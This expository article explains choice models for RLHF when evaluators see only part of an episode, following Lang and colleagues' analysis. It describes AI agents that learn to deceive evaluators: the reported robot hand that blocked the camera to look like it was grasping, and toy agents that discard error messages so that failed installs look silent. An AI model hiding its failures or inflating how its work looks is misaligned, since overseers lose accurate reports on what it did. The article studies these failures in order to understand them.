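# Choice models for human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what happened

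## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They suit tasks whose goal people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. Usually, a human evaluator compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. A program infers a score for behaviour from many such choices, then trains the system to earn a high score. This inference requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how the evaluator's choices depend on what they value. Under the standard choice model, the evaluator sees everything that happened. Often the evaluator sees only part of it and has to guess the rest, and newer models try to describe choices made in that situation.

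### States, rewards and returns

For example, a robot hand has to pick up a ball while a camera films it. The world is always in one of three *states*: the hand is parked away from the ball, hovering empty between the ball and the camera, or holding the ball. At each step the robot takes one of two *actions*, grasp or hover. Hovering always leaves the hand empty in front of the ball. If the hand is empty, grasping picks up the ball with probability 4/5 and otherwise leaves the hand empty in front of it. If the hand already holds the ball, grasping keeps hold of it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* function R assigns each state a number, here 1 for holding the ball and 0 otherwise.

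Let each episode start with the hand parked and last two steps, so that its state sequence s has three entries. The *return* G is the sum of the rewards along the sequence, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a hand that gets the ball at once and keeps it (the quick grasp) earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A hand that fumbles and succeeds on the second try (the late grasp) earns 0.81, and a hand that hovers throughout earns 0. Because grasps sometimes fail, the measure of a policy is its average return, J, over the sequences it produces. Always grasping has J ≈ 1.50 and always hovering has J = 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would find the better policy by trial and error if it were given R.

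### The feedback loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for tasks where nobody can write down a suitable reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that most later work builds on. The system has two neural networks, a policy and an estimate of the reward, and trains them through three processes that run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher estimated reward. In the second, a program selects pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. In the third, supervised learning refits the reward estimate to all the comparisons so far.

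The loop needs little human time. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. People also have to keep making comparisons as the policy changes. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

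Developers of language models apply the same scheme to prompts and responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the prompt serves as the state and the response as the action. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses.

### The standard choice model

The step from choices to rewards runs through one formula. In the notation of Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the probability that the evaluator prefers sequence s to sequence s′ is

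P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) = ½, so equal returns give a coin toss. The positive number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the evaluator picks the option they value more. Between the quick grasp and the late grasp the difference in return is 1.71 − 0.81 = 0.9. With β = 1 the evaluator picks the quick grasp with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)) ≈ 0.71. Other values of β give very different evaluators with the same values:

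| β | Quick grasp over late grasp (difference 0.9) | Quick grasp over hovering (difference 1.71) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.9998 |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call a person who chooses by this rule Boltzmann-rational. As β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a constraint that the chosen option's return is at least as high as the other's. They also derive the rule from a person who settles for a good enough option. If we assume only that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a fixed amount on average, and so use the maximum-entropy distribution, the exponential form follows. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

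The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula in the 1920s for rating chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952. Bradley recalls in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that his interest came from sensory tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly, so it is easier to judge a few samples at a time. Each item i gets a positive worth πᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Setting each worth to e^(βG) turns this ratio into the logistic formula above. In Bradley and Terry's example, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. The first judge's estimated worths were 0.05 for the first diet and 0.47 for the second, which gives a 90% chance of preferring the second. The other judge's estimated worths give a 36% chance.

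The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same ratio in 1959 from his choice axiom, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Under this axiom, the chance of picking i from a smaller menu S equals its chance on the full menu T divided by the total chance, on T, of everything in S. Removing options therefore doesn't change the odds between the remaining ones. If each option's worth is proportional to its chance on the full menu, the axiom gives Bradley and Terry's ratio for a menu of two items. A third derivation, from economics, appears in the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). It assumes that the person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which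 is bell-like but skewed, the choice probabilities are logistic. Normally distributed errors lead instead to Louis Thurstone's model, which usually fits about equally well.

Bradley reports that the model usually fits data from food technology and consumer testing. This is decent evidence for the curve, but a taster has tried both samples, so it is only weak evidence that the curve fits the choices of an evaluator who is missing part of what they are judging.

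Christiano and colleagues left β out of the formula, which makes no difference because the fitted reward can scale up or down to compensate. They also left out discounting, thereby treating the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. Finally, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so no predicted probability can exceed 0.95. Without this assumption, the predicted error rate falls towards zero as the difference in return grows, whereas real raters keep making mistakes at some constant rate. The logistic model without the random-answer assumption is still widely used in RLHF, as Zeng and colleagues wrote in October 2026.

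### What the choices determine

Identifiability is the question of how much of the reward a learner can recover when the model is exactly right and comparisons are unlimited. The answer is encouraging when the evaluator sees everything.

The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so one can run it backwards. If the evaluator picks s over s′ with probability p, then

β(G(s) − G(s′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

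If the quick grasp beats the late grasp in 71.1% of trials and β = 1, a learner can calculate the difference in their returns as ln(0.711/0.289) ≈ 0.9. Repeating this for every pair gives all the differences but not the returns themselves, because adding the same constant to every return leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Lang and colleagues state as a proposition that the choice probabilities determine the return function up to an additive constant, a result they take from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). Adding a constant changes J by the same amount for all policies, so the best policy stays the best. If β is unknown, the scale of the returns is also unknown, but this does not change the ranking of policies either.

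The comparisons do not fully determine the reward on single states. In the robot example, they show that holding the ball is worth 1 more than hovering in front of it, but not what the parked state is worth. Every episode passes through the parked state exactly once, at the start, so a reward of −50 there would lower every return by 50 and change no choice. Adding 3 to the reward of each of the other two states would also change no choice.

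Skalse and colleagues work out the general pattern for rewards on transitions, where a transition is a move from a state s by an action a to a next state s′. Suppose a function Φ on states has the same value k at all possible starting states and is zero at terminal ones. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition changes every episode's total by −k, because what one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. This change is called potential shaping, and it preserves the best policies. Apart from it, comparisons of whole episodes leave undetermined only the rewards of transitions that no episode can reach. In practice, learners choose by convention among the rewards that the comparisons cannot distinguish. Christiano and colleagues, for example, rescaled their estimated rewards to mean zero and constant spread.

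The recovery depends on the evaluator making mistakes. An evaluator who never erred would reveal only the order of the returns, not the gaps between them. The order may not be enough to choose between plans when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a cautious plan always produces a middling episode, and a risky plan produces the best or the worst episode with equal chance. If the three returns are 0, 1 and 10, the risky plan is better, with an average of 5; if they are 0, 9 and 10, the cautious plan is better. A flawless evaluator makes the same choices between episodes in both cases. A Boltzmann-rational evaluator errs more often when two options are closer in value, so the frequency of errors measures the gap.

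Skalse and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data, which in effect means asking the evaluator to compare each pair repeatedly, and that people are unlikely to follow the assumed process exactly. The guarantee can also fail if the environment changes and the trained system enters states that no training episode could reach, because the learned reward is arbitrary there. None of these caveats concerns the assumption that the evaluator saw the episode.

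### When the evaluator sees less

That assumption failed almost at once. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the public announcement of the method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, which made evaluators watching the video think it was grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the video to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

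No value of β describes what went wrong. The standard model assumes that an evaluator makes random errors around the true difference in return, so more comparisons average the errors out. But the people watching the robot hand may have been perfectly consistent, and then more comparisons of the same kind of video would only have reinforced the mistake. The white lines changed what the evaluators could see, so a model of such cases needs to describe their view.

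Lang and colleagues model what the evaluator sees with an *observation kernel*, P_O(o | s), the probability that the evaluator receives observation o when the state is s. Multiplying these probabilities over the time steps of an episode gives the probability of each observation sequence. In the simplest case, each state always produces the same observation, but different states can still look alike. If the camera in the example sits behind the hand, "in front of the ball" and "holding the ball" produce the same image, so the quick grasp, the late grasp and hovering all produce the same film. The returns of these three behaviours are 1.71, 0.81 and 0. The standard model with β = 1 predicts that the evaluator prefers the quick grasp to hovering 85% of the time, even though the evaluator has no reason to prefer either of two identical films.

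The kernel applies only to the evaluator, not to the policy. Christiano and colleagues had a single kind of observation in their formal set-up, the one the agent receives, and the clips were a visualisation of it. Lang and colleagues give the policy access to the full state but the evaluator only observations, so the policy can act differently in states that the evaluator cannot tell apart. In their everyday example, ChatGPT reads web pages that its user never sees, and the user then gives the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those pages can affect the user's verdict only through the answer on the screen and the user's beliefs about what lies behind it.

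## Theory: choosing between observations by believed return

The observation kernel describes what the evaluator sees but not what they infer from it. To account for that inference, Lang and colleagues keep the logistic formula of the standard choice model but replace the true return with the return the evaluator expects after seeing the observations.

### From observation to choice

Let o be an observation sequence, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the evaluator assigns to the state sequence s after seeing o. For each o, these probabilities add up to 1. The *believed return* of o is the average of the returns, weighted by the evaluator's belief:

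(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

The dot stands for matrix multiplication. If we write the beliefs into a table with one row per observation sequence and one column per state sequence, we get the *belief matrix* B. Multiplying B by the list of returns G gives the believed returns of all observation sequences at once. The evaluator then prefers o to o′ with probability

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

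Suppose someone watching the robot hand from behind thinks there is a 60% chance of a quick grasp (return 1.71), a 10% chance of a late grasp (0.81) and a 30% chance that the hand only hovered (0). The believed return of the film is 0.6 × 1.71 + 0.1 × 0.81 ≈ 1.11. Every episode produces this same film, so the evaluator prefers either of two episodes with probability 0.5. Suppose a side camera then films one of the two episodes and clearly shows an empty hand. The evaluator compares 1.11 with 0 and prefers the film from behind with probability 0.75, even if the hand was empty in that episode too.

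The model reduces to the standard one if every state sequence produces its own observation sequence and the evaluator always reads it correctly. Each row of B then has a single 1, in the column of the state sequence that occurred, so B is the identity matrix and B·G equals G. Even if the camera records everything, B is not the identity when the evaluator misreads the recording, and the model treats that misreading just as it treats a blocked view.

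### The belief as a grounding function

The new formula belongs to a family that Jeon and colleagues had already described. They interpret many kinds of human behaviour as *reward-rational choices*, which have two ingredients. One is the set of options the person chose from. The other is a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into a probability distribution over things the robot might do. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

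exp(β · average reward under ψ(c))

The translation is necessary because many options have no reward of their own. For example, Jeon and colleagues ground the sentence "Avoid the rug" in all paths that stay off the rug, each equally likely. They ground switching the robot off in the path so far, followed by standing still. Comparisons seemed to need no translation because the options were already pieces of robot behaviour, and Jeon and colleagues listed the grounding function for comparisons as the identity.

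Under partial observation the options are films or logs, which must be translated into distributions over what may have happened. Lang and colleagues use the evaluator's belief for this, setting ψ(o) = B(· | o). If two options have believed returns x and y, the rule gives the first a probability of e^(βx)/(e^(βx) + e^(βy)), which equals σ(β(x − y)). The earlier justification of the exponential form still applies, but now to a person who settles for an option whose believed return falls short of the best available by a fixed amount on average.

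The belief B(s | o) is not easy to obtain, even though the model belongs to this family. A designer can decide how a robot should interpret "Avoid the rug", and can consult other speakers of the language. But B(s | o) describes what one evaluator believes, which can differ from person to person.

### Where the belief may come from

One possible source is Bayesian reasoning. Lang and colleagues describe an ideal evaluator who knows how episodes start, how the world responds to actions and how states produce observations. This evaluator doesn't know which policy is acting, and so begins with a prior, B(π), over the possible policies π. With each new observation they update a joint belief about the policy and the states so far:

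B(s₀…sₜ₊₁, π | o₀…oₜ₊₁) ∝ P_O(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) · [Σₐ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) π(a | sₜ)] · B(s₀…sₜ, π | o₀…oₜ)

The last factor is the belief before the new observation. The bracket is the probability that policy π takes the world from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, where T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) is the probability that action a causes this transition. The first factor is the probability that the new state produces the evaluator's latest observation. The ∝ means that the evaluator rescales the results to add up to 1. At the end of the episode, the evaluator sums over the policies, which leaves B(s | o).

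If each state always produces the same observation, the evaluator updates by ruling out every state sequence that could not have produced o and rescaling the prior probabilities of the rest. For the robot hand, the film rules out no sequences, so the evaluator's beliefs stay equal to the prior. If the evaluator thinks the robot either always grasps or always hovers, with equal probability, and a grasp works 4/5 of the time, they assign 0.40 to the quick grasp, 0.08 to the late grasp and 0.52 to an empty hand throughout. The believed return is then 0.75. For an evaluator who is 90% sure that the robot always grasps, the same film gives a believed return of 1.35.

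Lang and colleagues also show that if this ideal evaluator knows the policy exactly, the believed return averaged over the policy's episodes equals the true average return J. The evaluator can still misjudge single episodes, but the mistakes cancel. If the robot always grasps and the evaluator knows it, they value every film at 1.50, which is the policy's J. Lang and colleagues rightly call this case unrealistic, particularly since the policy keeps changing during training. But it shows that, for an otherwise perfect reasoner, systematic error can only come from the prior over policies.

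None of the main results requires the evaluator to be Bayesian. The belief can be any probability distribution over state sequences, including one that assigns zero probability to what happened. This generality is useful because the people who watched OpenAI's simulated hand wrongly thought it was grasping the object, and a model of their choices has to allow for that error.

### A log file with a gap

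The robot hand is a poor test of the model because all its films are alike. Lang and colleagues use a software task in which the logs differ. An AI agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The evaluator sees only a log of the output. Installing the drivers always works, but installing CUDA may fail, and always fails without the drivers. The agent can use the ordinary CUDA command, which logs both success and failure, or add `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages so that the log shows only a success. The agent can also stop at any point.

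Installing the drivers earns a reward of +1, and a working CUDA installation earns +10. A failure that appears in the log has a reward of −5, and a hidden failure has a reward of −(5 + r), where r ≥ 0 measures how much the evaluator minds the concealment. Rewards are not discounted. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but shows nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. The evaluator's suspicion, p_H, is the probability they assign to the hidden failure. The table gives the belief matrix for r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, restricted to episodes in which the agent installs the drivers first. The number under each course of events is its true return.

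| What the log shows about CUDA | Agent stopped (1) | Hidden failure (−5) | Visible failure (−4) | Success, ordinary command (11) | Success, errors discarded (11) | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| An error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| A success | 0 | 0 | 0 | q | 1 − q | 11 |

The evaluator can't tell from a success message which command the agent used, but both cases have the same return, so q doesn't affect the believed return. Two more logs can occur if the agent skips the drivers. A completely empty log means that the agent either did nothing (return 0) or hid a failure (−6), and with the same suspicion the log's believed return is −3. A log with only a CUDA error has a believed return of −5.

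The evaluator now compares the silent log with the visible failure. The believed returns are −2 and −4, so at β = 1 the evaluator chooses the silent log with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. If the silent log in fact hides a failure, the true returns are −5 and −4, and a fully informed evaluator would choose it with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The two evaluators have the same values and the same β, and differ only in what they know. An agent trained on the first evaluator's choices can learn to hide its errors.

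More suspicion helps only up to a point. The believed return of the silent log is 1 − p_H(5 + r), so the evaluator prefers it to the visible failure more often than not as long as p_H is below 5/(5 + r). When r = 1, this threshold is 5/6, and an evaluator who is certain that silence means failure prefers the silent log with probability 0.27, as does the informed evaluator. But the suspicious evaluator also gives probability 0.27 to preferring an agent that installed the drivers and stopped, which an informed evaluator would prefer to the visible failure 99% of the time. Because the two episodes leave identical logs, an evaluator cannot judge both correctly at any level of suspicion.

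A Bayesian evaluator's suspicion would again come from their prior over policies. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Among agents that start with the drivers, the evaluator expects 20% to stop there, 40% to use the ordinary command and 40% to discard errors. In 100 episodes they expect 20 silent logs from agents that stopped and 20 from agents that hid a failure, which gives p_H = 0.5. If their prior gave no weight to agents that discard errors, p_H would be 0, and no number of silent logs could raise it.

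### When the observations are random

In the software task, the events determine the log completely. In other cases chance plays a part in what the evaluator sees, for example when they check a randomly chosen page of a long transcript. Someone who knows what happened in two episodes, but not what the evaluator saw of them, then has to average over the possible observations. Lang and colleagues write the resulting probability as

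P(s ≻ s′) = E[σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])]

where E is the average over the observation sequences o and o′ that s and s′ may produce. There are now two averages, on different sides of the logistic function. The evaluator averages *returns* over what may have happened, and does so before choosing. The outside average is over *choice probabilities*, and nobody in the situation carries it out in their head.

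In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 2. The evaluator gets a signal that correctly identifies the action taken two-thirds of the time, and considers both actions equally likely before seeing it. A signal for b has a believed return of ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 1 = 1, and a signal for a has a believed return of 0. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers a signal for b to a signal for a with probability 0.73. If the evaluator had seen the actions directly, they would have preferred b with probability 0.95.

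When the evaluator compares an episode with action b to one with action a, both signals are right in 4/9 of cases and both are wrong in 1/9. In the remaining 4/9, the signals are the same and the evaluator tosses a coin. The evaluator therefore picks b with probability 0.58 at β = 1 and 0.67 at β = 10. However reliable the evaluator is, they can't do better than a coin toss when the two signals are the same. Averaging the believed returns first, which gives ⅔ for b and ⅓ for a, and then applying the logistic function once also happens to give 0.58 at β = 1, but it incorrectly gives 0.97 at β = 10.

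This matters for a learner that infers returns from choices by taking the logarithm of the odds, as in the standard model. From the 0.67, the learner would infer a gap of 0.07 between the two actions, although their average believed returns differ by 0.33, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The problem disappears if each state sequence produces only one observation sequence, or if the learner has a record of what the evaluator saw, as it might when a program generates the observations.

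### What the model assumes about evaluators

The most demanding assumption is that people choose by expected value, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic even if the calculation is only implicit. Changing this assumption substantially changes the predictions in the software task. An evaluator who averages over the possible explanations of the silent log prefers it to the visible failure with probability 0.88. With the same values and the same 50% suspicion, an evaluator who pictures one explanation at random and judges by that prefers it with probability 0.63. A cautious evaluator who assumes the worst explanation prefers it with probability 0.27. Uncertainty also has no separate effect in the model, so a log that is equally likely to mean 1 or −5 counts the same as a log that certainly means −2.

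The inverse temperature β is fixed too, so the evaluator is equally reliable with a log of three lines or three thousand. The evaluator also carries nothing over from one comparison to the next, so catching the agent hiding an error would not raise p_H the next time. Lang and colleagues contrast this with work by Kausik and colleagues, in which the choices depend on a changing internal state, somewhat like a mood. Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. This excludes cases such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing.

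Finally, the evaluator needs a probability for every possible course of events. The software task has only eight, but a task with ten states and twenty steps can have up to 10²⁰. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider this requirement unrealistic and instead model the evaluator as forming beliefs about a limited set of features.

Lang and colleagues answer such objections by calling their model optimistic. Real people are less rational than the evaluator in the formula, so the researchers expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive. They also give an example in which no choice rule would help. An agent can take action a, b or c. Action c is the best, although it occasionally slips and produces the outcome of a. When c doesn't slip, its outcome looks the same to the evaluator as the outcome of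 b. Whatever rule the evaluator follows, a learner that takes the choices at face value has to give these two outcomes the same value. The trained agent then has no reason to prefer c. If that value is higher than the value of a's outcome, the agent picks b, which never slips, and if it is lower, the agent picks a.

The reply works well when the aim is to show that training can go wrong. If training goes wrong even with an evaluator who weighs every possibility correctly, there is little reason to expect less careful people to avoid the same problem. But not every departure from the model makes things worse. The cautious evaluator in the software task is less rational by the model's standards, yet much harder to fool with a silent log, though also unfair to agents that simply stopped. The reply also doesn't support attempts to infer people's values from their choices, because those require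 the formula to be accurate. If an evaluator is worse than the model assumes, the learner will infer the wrong values.

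## Theory: what is learned when the hidden part is ignored

A *naive learner* is a program that fits the standard choice model, and so treats every choice as if the evaluator had seen the whole episode. If the evaluator chooses by believed return, the program learns how good each episode looks to them. Lang and colleagues derive what training on this result rewards, and prove that such training goes wrong in at least one of two ways.

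### What the naive learner infers

Suppose that each state always produces the same observation, and write O(s) for the observation sequence that comes from the state sequence s. The evaluator prefers s to s′ with probability

σ(β[(B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(s′))])

The naive learner assumes that this probability equals σ(β[G̃(s) − G̃(s′)]), where G̃ is the return function it is looking for. Running σ backwards, as in the standard model, shows that the two differences in square brackets are equal, which determines G̃ up to an additive constant. The result is the *observation return function*:

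G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

When the hidden part is ignored, the learned return for each episode is the return the evaluator believes it had, based on what they saw. In the CUDA task, with r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, an agent that stops after installing the drivers and an agent that hides a failed CUDA installation both get −2, although their true returns are 1 and −5 respectively.

Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest average G_obs over its episodes, which is the policy's apparent value, J_obs. Lang and colleagues state this formally in Proposition 4.1: with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, a policy that maximises J_obs is optimal by the standards of RLHF. Both J and J_obs are weighted averages of the true returns. J weights each course of events by how often it happens, while J_obs weights it by the average probability the evaluator assigns to it.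 Training therefore favours policies that make the evaluator believe good events happened.

The derivation requires deterministic observations, because random ones distort the inferred returns, as with the noisy signals in the previous section. It also assumes that the learner can assign any return to each episode, whereas many learners calculate returns by adding up rewards for individual states. This restriction makes no difference in the CUDA task. Rewards of 1 for the drivers, 13 for a working CUDA installation, −2 for a visible failure and 0 for a hidden failure reproduce G_obs up to a constant, so the agent learns no penalty for a hidden failure.

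Lang and Forré later reached the same return function from their more general, feature-based model.

### Overestimates and underestimates

The evaluator can err in either direction, and Lang and colleagues measure the two separately:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The overestimation error E⁺ is 3 for the hidden CUDA failure, because the episode looks worth −2 but is worth −5. The underestimation error E⁻ is 3 for the agent that stops after the drivers. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the episodes of a policy π. In a question-answering task where a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the evaluator is always sure of their verdict, Ē⁺ is the share of answers that are wrong but look right, and Ē⁻ is the share that are right but look wrong.

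For every episode, E⁺ minus E⁻ equals G_obs minus G. The same holds for the averages:

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The two failures compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref, which in the main theorem is the policy with the highest true value. *Deceptive inflation* means that

Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

so the evaluator overestimates by more, and the policy looks better. *Overjustification* means that

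Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

so the evaluator underestimates by less, but at the expense of what they actually value.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, who co-wrote these definitions, illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see the child cleaning, which wastes time and blocks their view of the television. The term "overjustification" comes from psychology, where it describes an outside reward weakening a person's own motivation for a task.

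Calling overjustification a failure is odd, since the evaluator ends up better informed. When Filan raised this with Emmons, Emmons said he wouldn't necessarily call it a new danger. He accepted a description of it as a tax on caution, because an evaluator who refuses to trust the agent blindly has to give something up to get proof. This resembles what economists call costly signalling, where people give something up to demonstrate a quality they really have. In overjustification, though, the evaluator bears the loss and the agent gets the approval.

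### Why at least one failure must occur

Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues applies when observations are deterministic, the truly best policy π\* does not maximise J_obs, and the trained policy π_obs maximises J_obs but not J. The trained policy then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

The proof compares the trained policy with π\*. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its gap J_obs − J is larger. This gap equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so the trained policy must have a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. If Ē⁺ is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If Ē⁻ is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

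Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an amount. They define a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J. The trained policy's evaluation error exceeds that of the best policy by at least the true value lost:

[J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π\*) − J(π\*)] ≥ J(π\*) − J(π_obs)

A worse policy can only win if the evaluator's mistakes favour it by enough to cover the loss.

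The evaluator does not necessarily overrate the trained policy. Lang and colleagues give examples with four actions, a, b, c and d, where the evaluator can't tell the outcome of a from that of b, or the outcome of c from that of d, and considers both members of each pair equally likely. Suppose the outcomes have returns of 10, −20, 8 and 6, respectively, and d occasionally produces the outcome of b instead. Action a looks worth −5 and c looks worth 7, so training selects c. The evaluator underrates c, which is worth 8, but a would have been better. Now suppose the returns are 10, 8, 2 and 0, and a produces the outcome of d half the time. Training selects b, which is the best action, but the evaluator overrates it at 9 when it is worth 8. An audit that only checked whether an agent was at least as good as it looked would pass the first agent and fail the second.

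### Hiding errors in the CUDA task

Suppose a CUDA installation succeeds with probability p = 0.5 once the drivers are in place, with r = 1 and p_H = 0.5 as before. If the agent uses the ordinary command, a success is worth 11 and a visible failure −4, so the policy's true value is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If it discards error messages, a failure is worth −5 and the true value falls to 3.0. But the evaluator values the resulting silent log at −2, so the policy's apparent value is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5.

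| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| uses the ordinary command | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| discards error messages | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Policies that skip the drivers do worse by either measure, so training selects the agent that discards errors. This is deceptive inflation relative to the ordinary command. Discarding errors lowers the true value by 0.5 but raises the evaluation error by 1.5, so the agent looks better by 1.0.

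The choice between the two commands depends only on what happens when the installation fails, because their successes look equally good. The difference in apparent value is

(1 − p)[5 − p_H(5 + r)]

so discarding errors wins as long as p_H < 5/(5 + r). This is the same threshold at which the evaluator stops preferring a silent log to a visible failure, and the success rate p doesn't affect it. With r = 1, an evaluator who thinks that 80% of silent logs conceal a failure still trains an agent to conceal failures. The threshold falls as the evaluator minds concealment more, to 1/2 at r = 5 and 1/4 at r = 15. Above it, training selects the ordinary command, which is the best policy whenever p is above 1/3 and r is positive.

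### When suspicion backfires

Below p = 1/3, attempting the installation isn't worth the risk. A success adds 10 and a visible failure subtracts 5, so the two balance when successes are half as common as failures. The best policy is then to install the drivers and stop, but this leaves the same silent log as a hidden failure.

When p = 0.1 and the evaluator is very suspicious, with p_H = 0.9, stopping has a true value of 1 but looks worth −4.4. Discarding errors looks worth −2.86, and the ordinary command looks worth −2.5, which is also its true value. Training picks the ordinary command, so the agent visibly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator would otherwise suspect a hidden attempt. Compared with stopping, this lowers Ē⁻ from 5.4 to 0 and the true value from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification without deceptive inflation.

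An evaluator with less suspicion fares no better. At p_H = 0.5, stopping looks worth −2, the ordinary command −2.5 and discarding errors −0.7, so the agent hides its failures. In general, discarding errors looks better than stopping by

p[10 + p_H(5 + r)]

which is positive whenever success is possible at all. If the installation fails, the agent that discards errors leaves the same log as the agent that stopped, and if it succeeds, it leaves a much better one. No level of suspicion can make naive training choose the best policy here. An adviser who tells evaluators to be more sceptical would help when p = 0.5 and merely exchange one failure for the other when p = 0.1.

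### Proving success in the NumPy task

In the second software task of Lang and colleagues, a lack of log output may conceal a success instead of a failure. An agent installs Python and can then install the numerical library NumPy. With the default settings, the log shows errors but nothing when NumPy installs successfully. The `--verbose` flag makes the log show successes too, but the evaluator dislikes the extra length. The reward is 1 for installing Python, 5 for installing NumPy with the default settings, 5 − r for installing it with `--verbose`, where r is the penalty for the longer log, and −1 for a failure.

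If the log shows Python and nothing about NumPy, the agent may have stopped or may have installed NumPy quietly. Let p_D be the probability that the evaluator gives to the quiet success. The silent log then has a believed return of 1 + 5p_D. For p = 0.5 and r = 1, the values are:

| After installing Python, the agent | True value | Apparent value, p_D = 0.1 | Apparent value, p_D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
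| stops | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| installs NumPy with default settings | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| installs NumPy with `--verbose` | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Default settings are best, but training never selects them. They leave either the silent log that stopping would have left anyway or a visible failure, so stopping always looks better. The contest is between stopping, which looks worth 1 + 5p_D, and verbose logging, which looks worth p(6 − r). Stopping wins if

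p_D > (p(6 − r) − 1)/5

With these numbers the threshold is 0.3. If the evaluator is trusting and above the threshold, the agent skips NumPy and still gets credit for installing it, with an average overestimate of 4.5 when p_D = 0.9. If the evaluator is distrustful and below the threshold, the agent produces long logs that the evaluator didn't want, and providing this proof lowers the true value by 0.5.

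The agent that skips NumPy also satisfies the definition of overjustification. Compared with the default settings, Ē⁻ falls from 0.25 to 0 and the true value falls from 3 to 1. But the agent has not justified anything to the evaluator, who no longer underrates quiet successes only because there are none. The definition therefore covers more than agents that make an effort to inform the evaluator.

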